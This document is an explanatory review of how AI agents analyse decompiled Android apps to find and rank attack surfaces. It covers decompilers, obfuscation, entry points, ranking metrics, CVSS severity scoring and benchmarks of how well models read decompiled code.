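# Using AI agents to rank attack surfaces in decompiled mobile apps: capability and reliability

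## Decompiled Android apps, their attack surface and what an agent does with them

The attack surface of a program is the set of places where an attacker can feed input into it. Ranking an attack surface means ordering those places so that a tester or attacker starts with the ones most likely to lead to a vulnerability. Security analysts have long done this by hand for mobile apps, running the published app through a decompiler (a program that turns compiled code back into approximate source code) and reading the output. More recently, researchers have given the job to AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop and choose each step based on the results so far. Almost all the published evidence on how well this works concerns Android, partly because of how Android packages its apps.

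### What an APK contains and what a decompiler recovers

An Android app is packaged as an APK, an archive file that holds everything the app needs to run. Developers write most of the code in Java or Kotlin, and build tools compile it to bytecode, a compact form between source code and processor instructions. The APK also holds images, screen layouts, often native libraries (code in languages such as C++, compiled directly to processor instructions), and the manifest, a file that lists the app's parts and the permissions it needs.

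Bytecode is much easier to reverse than native code. Native programs can mix code and data, and the boundaries between functions can be hard to find. Android's bytecode format avoids both problems by storing every method in a highly structured container. *Android decompiler performance on benign and malicious apps* (Kargén, Mauthe and Shahmehri, 2023) tested four decompilers on about 13,600 popular apps from Google Play. The best of them, the free tool jadx, failed on only about 0.01% of methods. But the average app had 63,748 methods, so a typical app still had a few that jadx could not decompile, and jadx recovered just 21% of the apps in full. Combining the output of all four decompilers raised this to 90%.

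Those figures include only the failures that the decompilers reported. A decompiler can also produce code that looks correct but is wrong. *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation* (2020) compared recovered code with the behaviour of the original and found that, for 342 of 2,397 Java classes, at least one decompiler gave "deceptive" output. The rate may be different for Android apps, since these were Java programs, but the problem is still a concern because an agent reading such code gets no error message.

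Building an Android app removes some of what human readers rely on to understand its code. Compilers discard comments. Google's build tool R8 deletes unused code, merges classes, copies the body of one method into another and shortens names, so that com.example.MyActivity could become a.b.a (Android Developers, *Enable app optimization with R8*). R8 does this mainly to make apps smaller and faster, but renaming is also the most common kind of obfuscation, which means altering code before release to make it harder to read once decompiled. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) describes two other kinds. Control-flow modification makes the order in which code runs harder to follow, for instance by adding branches that never execute. String encryption makes text unreadable until the app decodes it as it runs.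 Packing goes further and encrypts all the bytecode, so a decompiler recovers only the wrapper program that decrypts it.

Estimates of how many apps use obfuscation or other protection differ widely. Niroshan and colleagues' classifiers labelled about 56% of 548,967 Google Play APKs as obfuscated, nearly all of them by renaming, and the share was over 90% among the top 1,000 apps. *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild*, by a researcher at the security firm Quarkslab, found packers, obfuscators or other protection in only 96,169 of nearly 2.5 million apps, or about 4%. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Quarkslab's count relies on the signatures of 28 known protection products, and more than half its sample came pre-installed on phones, while Niroshan and colleagues' classifiers detect the short, meaningless names that ordinary build tools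 leave behind. Together, the studies suggest that the code of most popular apps has lost its original names and that heavy protection is uncommon overall, though Quarkslab found packers in up to 40% of apps in some Chinese markets.

Renaming leaves much of an app readable. An app has to call Android's own functions by their real names, so an agent can see that a.b.a reads the user's contacts even if it can't tell what a.b.a is for. The manifest also has to stay legible, because the operating system reads it before starting any part of the app.

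Analysts use other tools for native libraries, such as Ghidra or IDA Pro, and Kargén and colleagues note that native decompilers often fail to produce correct source code. This matters more than it used to because many apps now keep their main logic outside the bytecode. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two popular cross-platform frameworks as examples. Flutter compiles the developer's code into a native library, and React Native ships it as a bundle of JavaScript. React Native appears in 14 of the top 100 apps on Google Play. An agent with only jadx would miss much of what such an app does.

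### Entry points, and who can reach them

A conventional program starts in one place, a function called main(). Android apps have no main(). As Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains, an app consists of components, each of which is a separate entry point, and there are four types:

- An activity is a single screen, such as the one for composing an email.
- A service does work in the background, such as playing music.
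- A broadcast receiver reacts to announcements, such as a low battery.
- A content provider lets other apps query or change a set of data.

Activities, services and receivers respond to intents, which are messages by which one component asks another to do something. Content providers respond to queries.

A setting in the manifest mostly determines whether another app can start a component. Any app on the phone can call an "exported" component, but only the app itself and a few privileged or closely related callers can call one that isn't exported. For years developers could omit the setting, and the default then varied with the type of component and the version of Android. Android Developers' *android:exported* warns that this could expose internal components by accident. Since Android 12, components are not exported by default.

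Apps often have a good reason to export a component. For example, an email app exports its compose screen so that a camera app can send a photo to it. Android Developers lists four conditions that together create a permission flaw: the component is exported, the manifest requires no permission from callers, the component performs a sensitive task that the user has allowed this app to do, and its code makes no check of its own. A malicious app can then use the vulnerable app's privileges. An analyst can look up the first two conditions in the manifest, but checking the last two usually requires reading the code and understanding its purpose, which a language model might do better than a fixed rule. The manifest is also an incomplete list of entry points, since an app can register broadcast receivers from its code while it runs.

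Attackers can also get in through deep links and WebViews. A deep link is a web-style address that opens a particular place inside an app. Whoever writes the link chooses its parameters, so the app should treat them as untrusted. According to Android Developers, several apps can register for the same link, which can let a malicious app intercept it. A WebView is a browser window embedded in an app, and a badly configured one can leak the tokens that keep a user logged in. Most apps also communicate with a backend server, which has its own attack surface.

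Which of these entry points matter depends on the attacker. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026), a test of AI agents on 13 Android apps, defines two attackers. The first is a malicious app that the victim has installed on the same phone. It can send intents, query content providers and open deep links, but it has no special system permissions and none of the victim's passwords. The second is a remote attacker who has an ordinary account on the app's backend and tries to do things that the account should not allow. This attacker can send requests to the server but cannot access the victim's phone.

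The choice of attacker can change a ranking so much that a ranking which doesn't specify the attacker is hard to use and to grade. Home Assistant, one of the 13 apps, controls devices around the house and can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Up to version 2026.5.2, the Android app had an exported receiver that accepted location updates from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could fake the owner's arrival. That receiver belongs at or near the top of the list for the first attacker, a malicious app on the phone, but not on the list for the second, a remote attacker, because nobody can reach it from outside the phone. Termux, another of the apps, has no backend, so the remote attacker has nothing to attack.

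### The agent's work, step by step

*Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes a system called A2, whose stages are a reasonable guide to how such agents work. A2 first runs jadx on the APK and sets aside third-party libraries and Android's own framework code. It then extracts the components, permissions and communication rules from the manifest. A language model reads the manifest and the remaining code and reports suspected flaws, each with the relevant lines of code. A2 can also add the output of static analysers, conventional tools that check code against fixed rules without running it. Another model call drops reports unrelated to security, merges duplicates and combines the evidence. A second group of agents then tries to prove each suspected flaw by building a working demonstration and running it against the app in an emulator.

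Midway through this process, the agent follows input from an entry point to a sensitive operation, which is the step that most resembles a human analyst's work. In the Home Assistant case, the path runs from the receiver that accepts a location, through the code that forwards it, to the server that decides whether to open the door. The agent has to notice both that the path exists and that nothing along it checks who sent the message.

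An agent that skips library code has far less to read, but it will miss any vulnerabilities in that code. Obfuscation also makes it harder to tell library code from the app's own. The obvious way to recognise a library is by its package name, but recent versions of Google's build tools move classes out of their named packages by default.

The last step, ordering the candidates, gets little attention. Wang and Zhou say the stage that consolidates A2's findings filters them, removes duplicates and merges evidence, but they don't mention ranking. An agent can rank entry points early on, which determines what code it reads closely, and rank findings at the end, which determines what a human checks first. Mistakes in the early ranking are harder to spot because a flaw in code the agent never read closely won't appear in the final report.

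### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI "can analyse apps" usually run together several abilities:

- Reading is explaining correctly what a piece of recovered code does.
- Detecting is spotting that the code contains a vulnerability.
- Ranking is judging which entry points or findings deserve attention first.
- Validating is demonstrating that someone can really exploit the flaw.

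A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the next. It could describe the Home Assistant receiver accurately but not notice the missing check. It could notice the check but rank the problem below a dozen trivial ones, because it had not worked out that the location controls a door. Or it could rank the flaw first but fail to build a working demonstration. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that even some of A2's validated findings may be false, if the demonstration is misleading or incomplete.

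Research has concentrated on detection. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, puts detection and prioritisation under separate headings, and 32% of the papers it covers work on detection. The usual scores, precision and recall, reflect this focus. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that are reported. If an app has 10 vulnerabilities and an agent reports 20 findings, 8 of them real, its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. Calculating recall requires the true number of vulnerabilities, which nobody knows for an ordinary app from the store, so researchers measure it on apps with planted or previously known flaws.

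Precision and recall don't depend on the order of the findings. With time to check only ten, the analyst in this example would find all eight real ones if they were at the top of the list and none if they were at the bottom.

Analysts are short of time. Static analysers consider every path a program might take, so they cover a lot but raise many false alarms, and they usually scan the bundled libraries as well. Wang and Zhou describe teams spending days sorting through thousands of warnings, few of which turn out to matter. Agents may shorten that list, but they can also add findings that someone has to prioritise. Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited a single AI model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in one release, when in 2025 it had been shipping 20 to 30 security fixes a month.

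### Why the evidence is about Android

Part of the reason is where researchers choose to look. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) focuses on Android because its apps are more vulnerable than those on iOS, Apple's system for iPhones, and because Android has over 70% of the market. iOS apps are also harder to study. They compile to native code, and O'Reilly's *The Mach-O binary file format* explains that copies from the App Store stay encrypted until the phone runs them. Analysts can get around the encryption, but they still face the difficulties of working with native code.

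*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports on agents that searched Apple's operating systems rather than apps. They found several vulnerabilities in XNU, the core of both iOS and macOS, including a memory flaw that had been in macOS since September 2023 and that Apple fixed in March 2026. XNU is open source, so the agents mostly did not have to read decompiled code, but they also found a flaw in a closed-source driver that they could read only through a decompiler. That is a good sign for agents working on native code, but one driver is not enough to estimate how often they would succeed, or raise false alarms, on an ordinary iPhone app.

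## Tests of severity judgement and ranking order

Since precision and recall ignore order, a ranking needs measures of its own. The ones that people use to evaluate search engines carry over directly:

- Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are real vulnerabilities.
- Recall at k is the share of all the real vulnerabilities that appear among the first k items.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first real vulnerability. It is 1 if the top item is real, 1/2 if the first real one comes second, and so on.

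Suppose an app has 20 entry points and an attacker can exploit 3 of them. Agent A ranks these three 1st, 4th and 15th, while Agent B ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 5th.

| Entry points checked (k) | A: found | A: precision / recall | B: found | B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% / 33% | 0 | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% / 33% | 2 | 67% / 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% / 67% | 3 | 60% / 100% |
| 15 | 3 | 20% / 100% | 3 | 20% / 100% |

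Agent A has the better reciprocal rank, 1 against 1/2, but its list is ahead only if the analyst checks a single entry point. The lists tie at 2 and 4 entry points, B's is ahead at 3 and from 5 to 14, and they tie again after that. So the better ranking depends on how many entry points the analyst has time to check. It may also depend on whether the analyst is attacking or defending, since an attacker might need only one way in, while a defender wants to close all three.

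In a randomly shuffled list of these entry points, precision averages 15% at every k and recall at five averages 25%. Because only three entry points are exploitable, precision at five can't exceed 60%, so B's score is the best possible even though it looks mediocre.

Many security papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025), a study of findings in Node.js (JavaScript) packages, shows that F1 can be a poor measure of triage. Labelling every finding as vulnerable scored 0.841, which implies that about 73% of the findings were real, but it would save an analyst no work. One trained classifier scored 0.904, only slightly higher. However, the best models kept precision high among their top-ranked findings, which matters more to someone who will read only the first few.

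### Why a correct order is hard to establish

To score a ranking, researchers need something to compare it with. They can calculate precision at k and reciprocal rank by checking the list from the top down. Recall at k is harder because, like ordinary recall, it requires knowing the full set of flaws. If some flaws matter more than others, researchers also need to know how much each one matters.

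The usual way to rate severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains. An assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. Four are about how easy it is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Three are about harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, asks whether the exploit crosses from one security authority into another. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 4.0 and up count as medium, 7.0 and up as high, and 9.0 and up as critical.

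Assessors often disagree about severity, and even change their own ratings. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they reassessed the same vulnerabilities. Published ratings also conflict. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) examines four vulnerability reports with published ratings from both Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The ratings differed on three of the four. Huntr scored one report, about a missing password check, at 8.1 (high), while the NVD scored it at 3.5 (low). Huntr's rating counted an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed.

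Reference ratings are also becoming scarcer. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) explains that NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, stopped routinely scoring lower-priority vulnerabilities in April 2026.

The attacker's position affects the score directly. Part of the CVSS formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

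Each answer has a fixed weight. The weight for attack vector is 0.85 if the attacker can be anywhere on the network and 0.55 if the attack needs local access, as a malicious app on the same phone normally would. With the other three answers at their most severe (0.77, 0.85 and 0.85), exploitability is 3.9 for the network attacker and 2.5 for the local one. If the flaw does maximum harm without a change of scope, the total is 9.8 (critical) for the network attacker and 8.4 (high) for the local one.

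A vulnerability's impact depends partly on things outside the app. A server may reject a forged request that the app would let through, and an agent that has only the APK can't see the server's code. The impact also depends on who uses the app. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a US government scheme for deciding how urgently an organisation should act on a vulnerability. One of the scheme's four questions is how much an exploit would hurt the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. The government's public dataset has no answers to that question because they differ for each organisation, so Al Haddad and colleagues had to invent three example organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. The correct ranking may therefore differ by attacker and user.

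### The nearest tests of ranking

No published study appears to score how an agent ranks the entry points in a decompiled app. A2's efficiency ratio and MobileCybench's single submission, which in effect tests the agent's first choice, relate to prioritisation, but neither scores a ranking. The closest studies rank something else or sort apps into categories.

The closest is by Gross (2025), in *Sift or Get Off the PoC*. A firmware update had fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass a login, and it had changed 2,197 functions. The task was to find the function that contained the fix, given the vague description in the public security advisory. Gross first asked a model to score each function separately for relevance, but the scores were inconsistent even with a clear rubric. Asking the model to order a long list didn't work either, because it regularly left functions out. The tool that Gross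 built in response, SiftRank, never asks for a score and never shows the model more than a few functions at once:

1. It shuffles the functions and splits them into batches of about ten.
2. A model puts each batch in order of relevance to the advisory.
3. The tool reshuffles and repeats, up to 50 times, and averages each function's positions.
4. Once a stable dividing line emerges between relevant and irrelevant functions, it keeps the top group and starts again, until one function is left or the order stops changing.

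The first round takes at most about 11,000 model calls, whereas comparing every pair of functions would take 2.4 million. SiftRank identified the right function in 99 seconds for $0.82.

This result is encouraging for ranking by comparison, but it comes from one update with one known answer. The model also had the advisory, which described what to look for. An agent ranking the entry points of an unfamiliar app has only general knowledge of vulnerabilities to work from, and the app may contain several or none.

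Developers already use this kind of ranking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic searched open-source projects for new vulnerabilities. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants would get a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet would get a 5. Separate agents then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. The search found many serious bugs, but that isn't evidence that the order was good, because a large enough search could find many bugs even in a poor order. Judging the order would require comparing the yield from files rated 5 with that from files rated 1.

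Two studies deal with Android apps, and both look for malicious behaviour rather than flaws that an attacker could exploit in an honest app. *Towards Scalable and Interpretable Mobile App Risk Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MARS, a system built for an Android app store. MARS looks for eight kinds of risk, such as unwanted pop-ups or apps that change their function after installation. It uses user reviews, logs of the running app, antivirus alerts and store records as well as code. Specialised agents each examine one kind of evidence, and MARS reports a risk only if at least two pieces of evidence support each other and the pattern resembles that of apps the store has removed.

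Yang and colleagues tested MARS on 136 apps that analysts had labelled by hand. With its best model, MARS had a precision of 97.0%, a recall of 73.7% and an F1 of 0.838. The same model without the system around it had a precision of 15.3%, because it flagged nearly everything. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the rules about evidence. MARS's misses were spread unevenly across categories, and in one it missed 16 of 28 risky apps. On 2,096 unlabelled apps it flagged 106, and analysts confirmed 87 of them (82.1%). Nobody checked the other 1,990, so recall on that set is unknown.

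MARS doesn't rank the apps, and its precision doesn't show which of the 106 an analyst should open first. Yang and colleagues also report that MARS saves 60–90% of an analyst's time. Analysts estimated that figure after reading five sample reports, and nobody timed them.

By contrast, *RAML*, a short 2025 conference paper by Sun, Alecci and colleagues, includes a ranking step. The system is designed to find the malicious parts of an app already known to be malware. A model describes each class (a unit of code that groups related functions, called methods) in plain language. The system then searches these descriptions for ones that resemble a known malicious behaviour, such as sending text messages without the user's consent. A model re-ranks the best matches by relevance and scores each one, and another step identifies the individual methods responsible.

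Sun and colleagues first tested RAML on a demonstration app they wrote themselves, which had 51 classes and 165 methods. RAML flagged 4 classes and 19 methods, including all the malicious ones, with a precision of 75% for classes and 71% for methods. An analyst could therefore skip 88.5% of the methods. The same model, GPT-4.1, found 67% of the malicious classes and 58% of the malicious methods when simply asked to inspect each class.

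The second test used one real malware sample with 21 classes and 66 methods. RAML flagged 7 classes and 25 methods, and the researchers judged all of them to be malicious, but they did so by reviewing RAML's own output. Flagging 25 of 66 methods is also a much smaller reduction in work.

These scores apply to the final set of flagged code. Sun and colleagues don't score the re-ranking separately, and leave tests of each component to future work. Re-ranking would be hard to score in apps this small, because the order matters little when an analyst has only four classes to read. An app with tens of thousands of methods would be a much better test, but someone would have to label its malicious methods first.

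*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) uses larger programs and newer models. Eight models had to decide whether a decompiled program was malware after seeing about 40 of its functions, out of an average of 1,000. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.805, which is the average of its accuracy on malware and on harmless programs. So a model can often reach the right verdict after seeing about 4% of a program's functions. However, a conventional algorithm chose where the models would start, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have chosen well. The models also differed a lot in how readily they raised an alarm or passed a case on to a person, so the choice of model would affect which cases reach an analyst.

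### Severity scores

There is much more research on severity. Most of it gives a model a written description of a known vulnerability and compares the model's CVSS ratings with the official ones. This leaves out a hard part of an agent's job, which is working out the flaw from code, but an agent with the code can also look up details that a short description omits. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley, 2026) instead had models predict CVSS scores from snippets of C and C++ code, and found that a small model running locally could come close to the best cloud model.

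Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models on descriptions of over 31,000 vulnerabilities. The best, GPT-5, answered 79% of the CVSS questions correctly, compared with 57% for always giving the most common answer. It scored 88% on where the attacker has to be, 72% on the privileges required and 68% on the effect on availability. On attack complexity, it was less than a percentage point better than always answering "low". The researchers left out each vulnerability's official ID number because including it improved the scores a lot, as models could then recall the published rating.

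Dixit and colleagues trained a small model on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. In a sample of 2,000, it answered 87.5% of the CVSS questions correctly but got all eight right for only 48% of vulnerabilities. On the full test set, it predicted the correct severity level 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.1% for a much simpler method based on word counts. It rated 7,568 vulnerabilities critical, compared with 4,800 in the official data, and 48.7% of its critical ratings were correct. An analyst who starts with that group would find critical flaws far more often than by picking at random (about 13%), but about half the flaws in the group would be less severe.

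Nearly all these studies find that models overrate severity. Feng and colleagues gave eight models, most of them now old, 240 full reports from Huntr, which are longer than database entries and include the reporter's own account of the impact. At best, a model chose the correct severity level for 49.58% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have scored 39.17%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

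By reading the models' explanations for a few reports, Feng and colleagues identified three habits behind the inflation:

- Models count harm that might follow as if it had happened. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files without revealing any data, but every model that gave a usable rating put the loss of confidentiality at "high", on the grounds that further compromise could follow.
- They treat severe damage as evidence that an exploit crossed a security boundary, which CVSS treats as a separate question.
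- When a report leaves something out, they assume the worst.

The last of these could be a particular problem for decompiled apps, although nobody has tested it there. A low rating implies that no worse attack exists, and an agent that can't see the server often can't support that claim.

The models inflated severity scores unevenly. They moved low-severity reports up into the same levels as serious ones, so an analyst who works from the top down can no longer tell them apart. Uniform inflation, such as adding one point to every score, would have kept the order the same.

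Recent models are probably better, but the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from their developers. Feng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, on four reports. It computed every score correctly, which older models had not always done. But in one report it assumed an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rearranged that report to separate evidence from speculation, the score fell to 4.2.

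Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, come from larger samples. That month, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and to within one level in 98%. Exact agreement was lower in a larger sample in May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical, so the model had overrated about 31% of the real ones, and exact agreement across the sample was at most 62.4%. The sample included only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model underrated a serious flaw. All the findings came from open-source projects, where the model could read the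 original code.

Triage also involves rejecting invalid reports, and models have a similar bias here. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) used 9,942 reports from HackerOne, another platform that pays for vulnerability reports, to test whether models could predict which ones human reviewers had accepted. GPT-5 and the other models did well on valid reports but often failed to recognise invalid ones. The human decisions are also an imperfect standard, since the study suggests that a reporter's reputation may have influenced them.

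### Repeated runs

An agent may produce a different ranking each time it analyses the same app. Direct measurements of this variation are hard to find, but researchers design their studies to account for it. Al Haddad and colleagues ran every prompt three times. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026), in which a model uses jadx and Ghidra to trace how sensitive data moves through an app, repeats each analysis several times and keeps a result only if it appears in more than half the runs.

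Voting of this kind reduces random errors. If a model reports a real flaw in 70% of runs and a spurious one in 30%, and the runs are independent, a majority vote over five runs would keep the real flaw 84% of the time and the spurious one 16% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently, and many severity errors seem to be of that type. Using different models might not help much either. All six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested gave the wrong answer on availability for the same 28.7% of vulnerabilities, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point over GPT-5 alone.

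## Tests of how well models read decompiled code

An agent that misunderstands the code behind an entry point can rank that entry point correctly only by luck, so tests of how well models read code give a rough idea of how good their rankings could be. Several of these tests use malware instead of legitimate apps with security flaws, partly because security firms publish reports on what particular malware does, and researchers can check a model's answers against those reports. Most of the models tested are out of date, but two studies from autumn 2026 used newer ones.

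### Obfuscation and lost names

*Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that code is obfuscated. The models read Smali, a text version of Android bytecode, whereas agents mostly work on decompiled code, according to the survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026). Smali is harder for people to read, but it avoids the mistakes that a decompiler can introduce.

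Ferrari and colleagues took ten open-source apps and made eleven versions of each: the original, nine with one kind of obfuscation each, and one processed by R8. They drew a random sample of classes from every version, asked a model five times whether each class looked obfuscated, and kept the majority answer. If the share of flagged classes exceeded a threshold, they labelled the whole app obfuscated. Every label was correct when they used GPT-5 mini, a threshold of 10%, and a prompt that listed the common obfuscation techniques.

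That perfect score was the best result from 162 combinations of model, prompt and threshold, all tried on the same apps. Only ten of the 110 versions were clean, so a method that wrongly flags 20% of clean apps would still have about an 11% chance of flagging none of them. The same setup labelled 72% of 1,000 Google Play apps as obfuscated. Two researchers checked 88 of those apps by hand, and on these the setup had a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%.

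The hand check implies that about 60% of the 1,000 apps were really obfuscated, close to the 56% that Niroshan and colleagues' classifiers found in a much larger sample. But when Ferrari and colleagues ran Niroshan and colleagues' tool on their own test apps, it flagged nine of the ten clean apps as obfuscated, so the two estimates may agree partly by chance.

When asked which technique a version used, GPT-5 mini was right 84% of the time overall. It recognised renamed classes every time, but recognised reflection, in which code looks up the method it will call by name as it runs, only 33% of the time. Reflection is probably the bigger problem for an agent that ranks entry points, because it hides which method the code will call next. GPT-5 mini was well behind the best models when the study came out in June 2026, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest that stronger models might do better.

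Models are much better at recognising that a name is meaningless than at working out the original. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, ran 51 Java projects through three obfuscators and a decompiler, then gave three open models two tasks. In the first, the models had to find the renamed classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to a class) in a piece of code. In the second, they were told which items had been renamed and had to give the original names. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had an F1 of up to 91.56% on the first task but recovered at most 16.42% of names exactly on the second. Four older name-recovery tools averaged 1.86%.

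Counting only exact matches understates how useful the guesses are. In one example, a model proposed getResource instead of getURL and logger instead of log, which would serve a reader almost as well. Field names were the easiest to recover. When given code retrieved from elsewhere in the project, DeepSeek got 33% of them exactly right, compared with 13% of class names and 10% of method names.

When DeepSeek was given the whole surrounding class instead of a single method, its exact recovery of names rose from 9.86% to 15.77%, but its score for spotting renamed items fell by 16 to 20 percentage points. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code caused the drop, though they didn't test this. The model scored highest at spotting renamed items when it could choose one or two items to look up. An agent that fetches code selectively might therefore do better on some reading tasks than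 a model that gets everything at once.

Queyrut and colleagues also found that control-flow obfuscation hurt performance on both tasks more than string encryption did. They used ordinary Java projects and didn't test R8, so the exact figures may not carry over to Android. The November 2026 study included at least one recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from July.

An approximate name may be enough to help a model choose where to look. He, She and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Code LLMs for Android Malware Analysis*, describe CAMA, a test built from 118 malware samples in 13 families, with 7,542,799 functions between them. Four open models had to summarise each function, suggest a better name for it and rate how malicious it was from 0 to 10. CAMA scores the answers in three ways:

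- Consistency measures whether a model agrees with itself. For example, the model rates a function from its code, then again from nothing but its own summary and suggested name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.813 for StarChat and 0.381 for CodeLlama.
- Fidelity measures whether the functions with the highest ratings matter. A separate classifier guesses the type of malware from the model's descriptions of all the functions, and then guesses again with the top-rated ones removed. Fidelity is the relative fall in its confidence, so a fall from 90% to 45% would score 0.5.
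- Semantic relevance measures how many words a model's final description of the app shares with a reference description. The best score on one common measure, METEOR, was 0.273 out of 1.

He and colleagues then replaced the function names in the code with each model's own suggestions and reran the test. With the eight top-rated functions removed, fidelity rose from 0.275 to 0.726 for StarChat and from 0.113 to 0.440 for CodeLlama. Semantic relevance, measured by METEOR, fell by about 10%, possibly because the maliciousness ratings had clustered in the middle of the scale.

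The gain in fidelity is large, but the measure looks noisy. Before renaming, the standard deviation of the scores across apps was larger than their average. For a third model, CodeT5, fidelity was 0.332 with two functions removed, 0.125 with five and 0.396 with eight. Semantic relevance is even weaker evidence, since GPT-4 wrote the reference descriptions and a good paraphrase can score badly. CAMA used these indirect measures because nobody had labelled which functions were malicious. All four models date from 2021 to 2023 and are far behind current ones, so CAMA doesn't show how well today's agents read decompiled code. It does suggest that an agent should rename functions as it works out what they do, as human analysts do.

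### Choosing functions and explaining what they do

*Beyond Classification* (Zheng, Qian et al., 2025) tested stronger models on more of an analyst's job. Its benchmark, MalEval, has 255 malware samples and 25 harmless apps that stand in for a malware detector's false alarms. MalEval first discards code that can't run by tracing calls from the methods that Android can call directly, an average of 733 per app, and keeping only the functions they reach. This cut about 3.19 million functions to 689,232. The model then describes each remaining function in plain language, much as in RAML, and rates how sensitive it is.

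MalEval scores four stages of an audit: choosing the functions that matter, finding the ones that call sensitive parts of Android, writing a report on what the app does, and clearing harmless apps. The first stage tests ranking indirectly, using the same idea of fidelity as CAMA. Removing the 10% of functions that a model had rated most sensitive reduced a malware classifier's confidence by only 9% to 17%, depending on the model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. The test may understate the models' ability, because malware often does the same thing in several places and the classifier could still have recognised it from the remaining functions. It is also hard to know how far these figures are above chance without a comparison that removes a random 10% of functions.

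Models chose much better when they had descriptions of the functions that call a given function and those it calls. Without these descriptions, Claude's score fell from 16.88% to 10.20%, and the other models' scores fell by 20% to 45%. The models still found functions that call sensitive parts of Android about as well as before, because that takes little more than recognising an Android function's name. Judging whether the call matters requires knowing what leads to it.

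The reports were mediocre. Another model, GPT-5 mini, graded them against reports from security firms, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 49.61%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared 23 of the 25 harmless apps but also 24 of the 255 malware samples. GPT-4o mini cleared none of the apps, harmless or malicious. Zheng and colleagues also combine the results into a "workload reduction" score, on which Claude came first with 50.67%. The score is an average of accuracy measures, so it doesn't mean that analysts would save half their time.

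Zheng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- A model found the individual behaviours but missed their purpose, and labelled a financial fraud campaign as adware.
- It reached the right conclusion for a shallow reason. One model inferred that an app was seizing control of the phone from a routine file-permission command, when the real evidence was the attack code that the app downloaded.
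- It trusted a familiar name. Attackers had hidden malware in a version of CamScanner, a popular document scanner, and the model explained the suspicious code as a commercial anti-tampering product.
- It judged each step separately and found nothing wrong, because every step used a legitimate Android function.

The last of these is the most worrying for ranking attack surfaces. In a non-malicious app with a flaw, every step is usually legitimate, and the flaw is often a missing check.

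When Zheng and colleagues added details from the manifest (the app's package name, components and signing certificate), DeepSeek-V3 cleared 92% of the harmless apps instead of 56%, but the quality of Gemini's reports fell by about a fifth. An agent needs the manifest to rank entry points, so it would matter if these details still worsened current models' output. Newer versions have replaced all the leading models in the study, but no one appears to have published MalEval results for the newer versions.

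### Tracing data through an app

Taint analysis traces data from a source, where it enters the code, to a sink, where it could cause harm. On Android, people mostly use it to find privacy leaks, such as the phone's location (the source) reaching a network connection or a log file (the sink). It can also find ways for an attacker to get in, if the source is input the attacker controls and the sink is a sensitive operation. In the Home Assistant flaw, the source is a location update from another app, and the sink is the decision to unlock the door.

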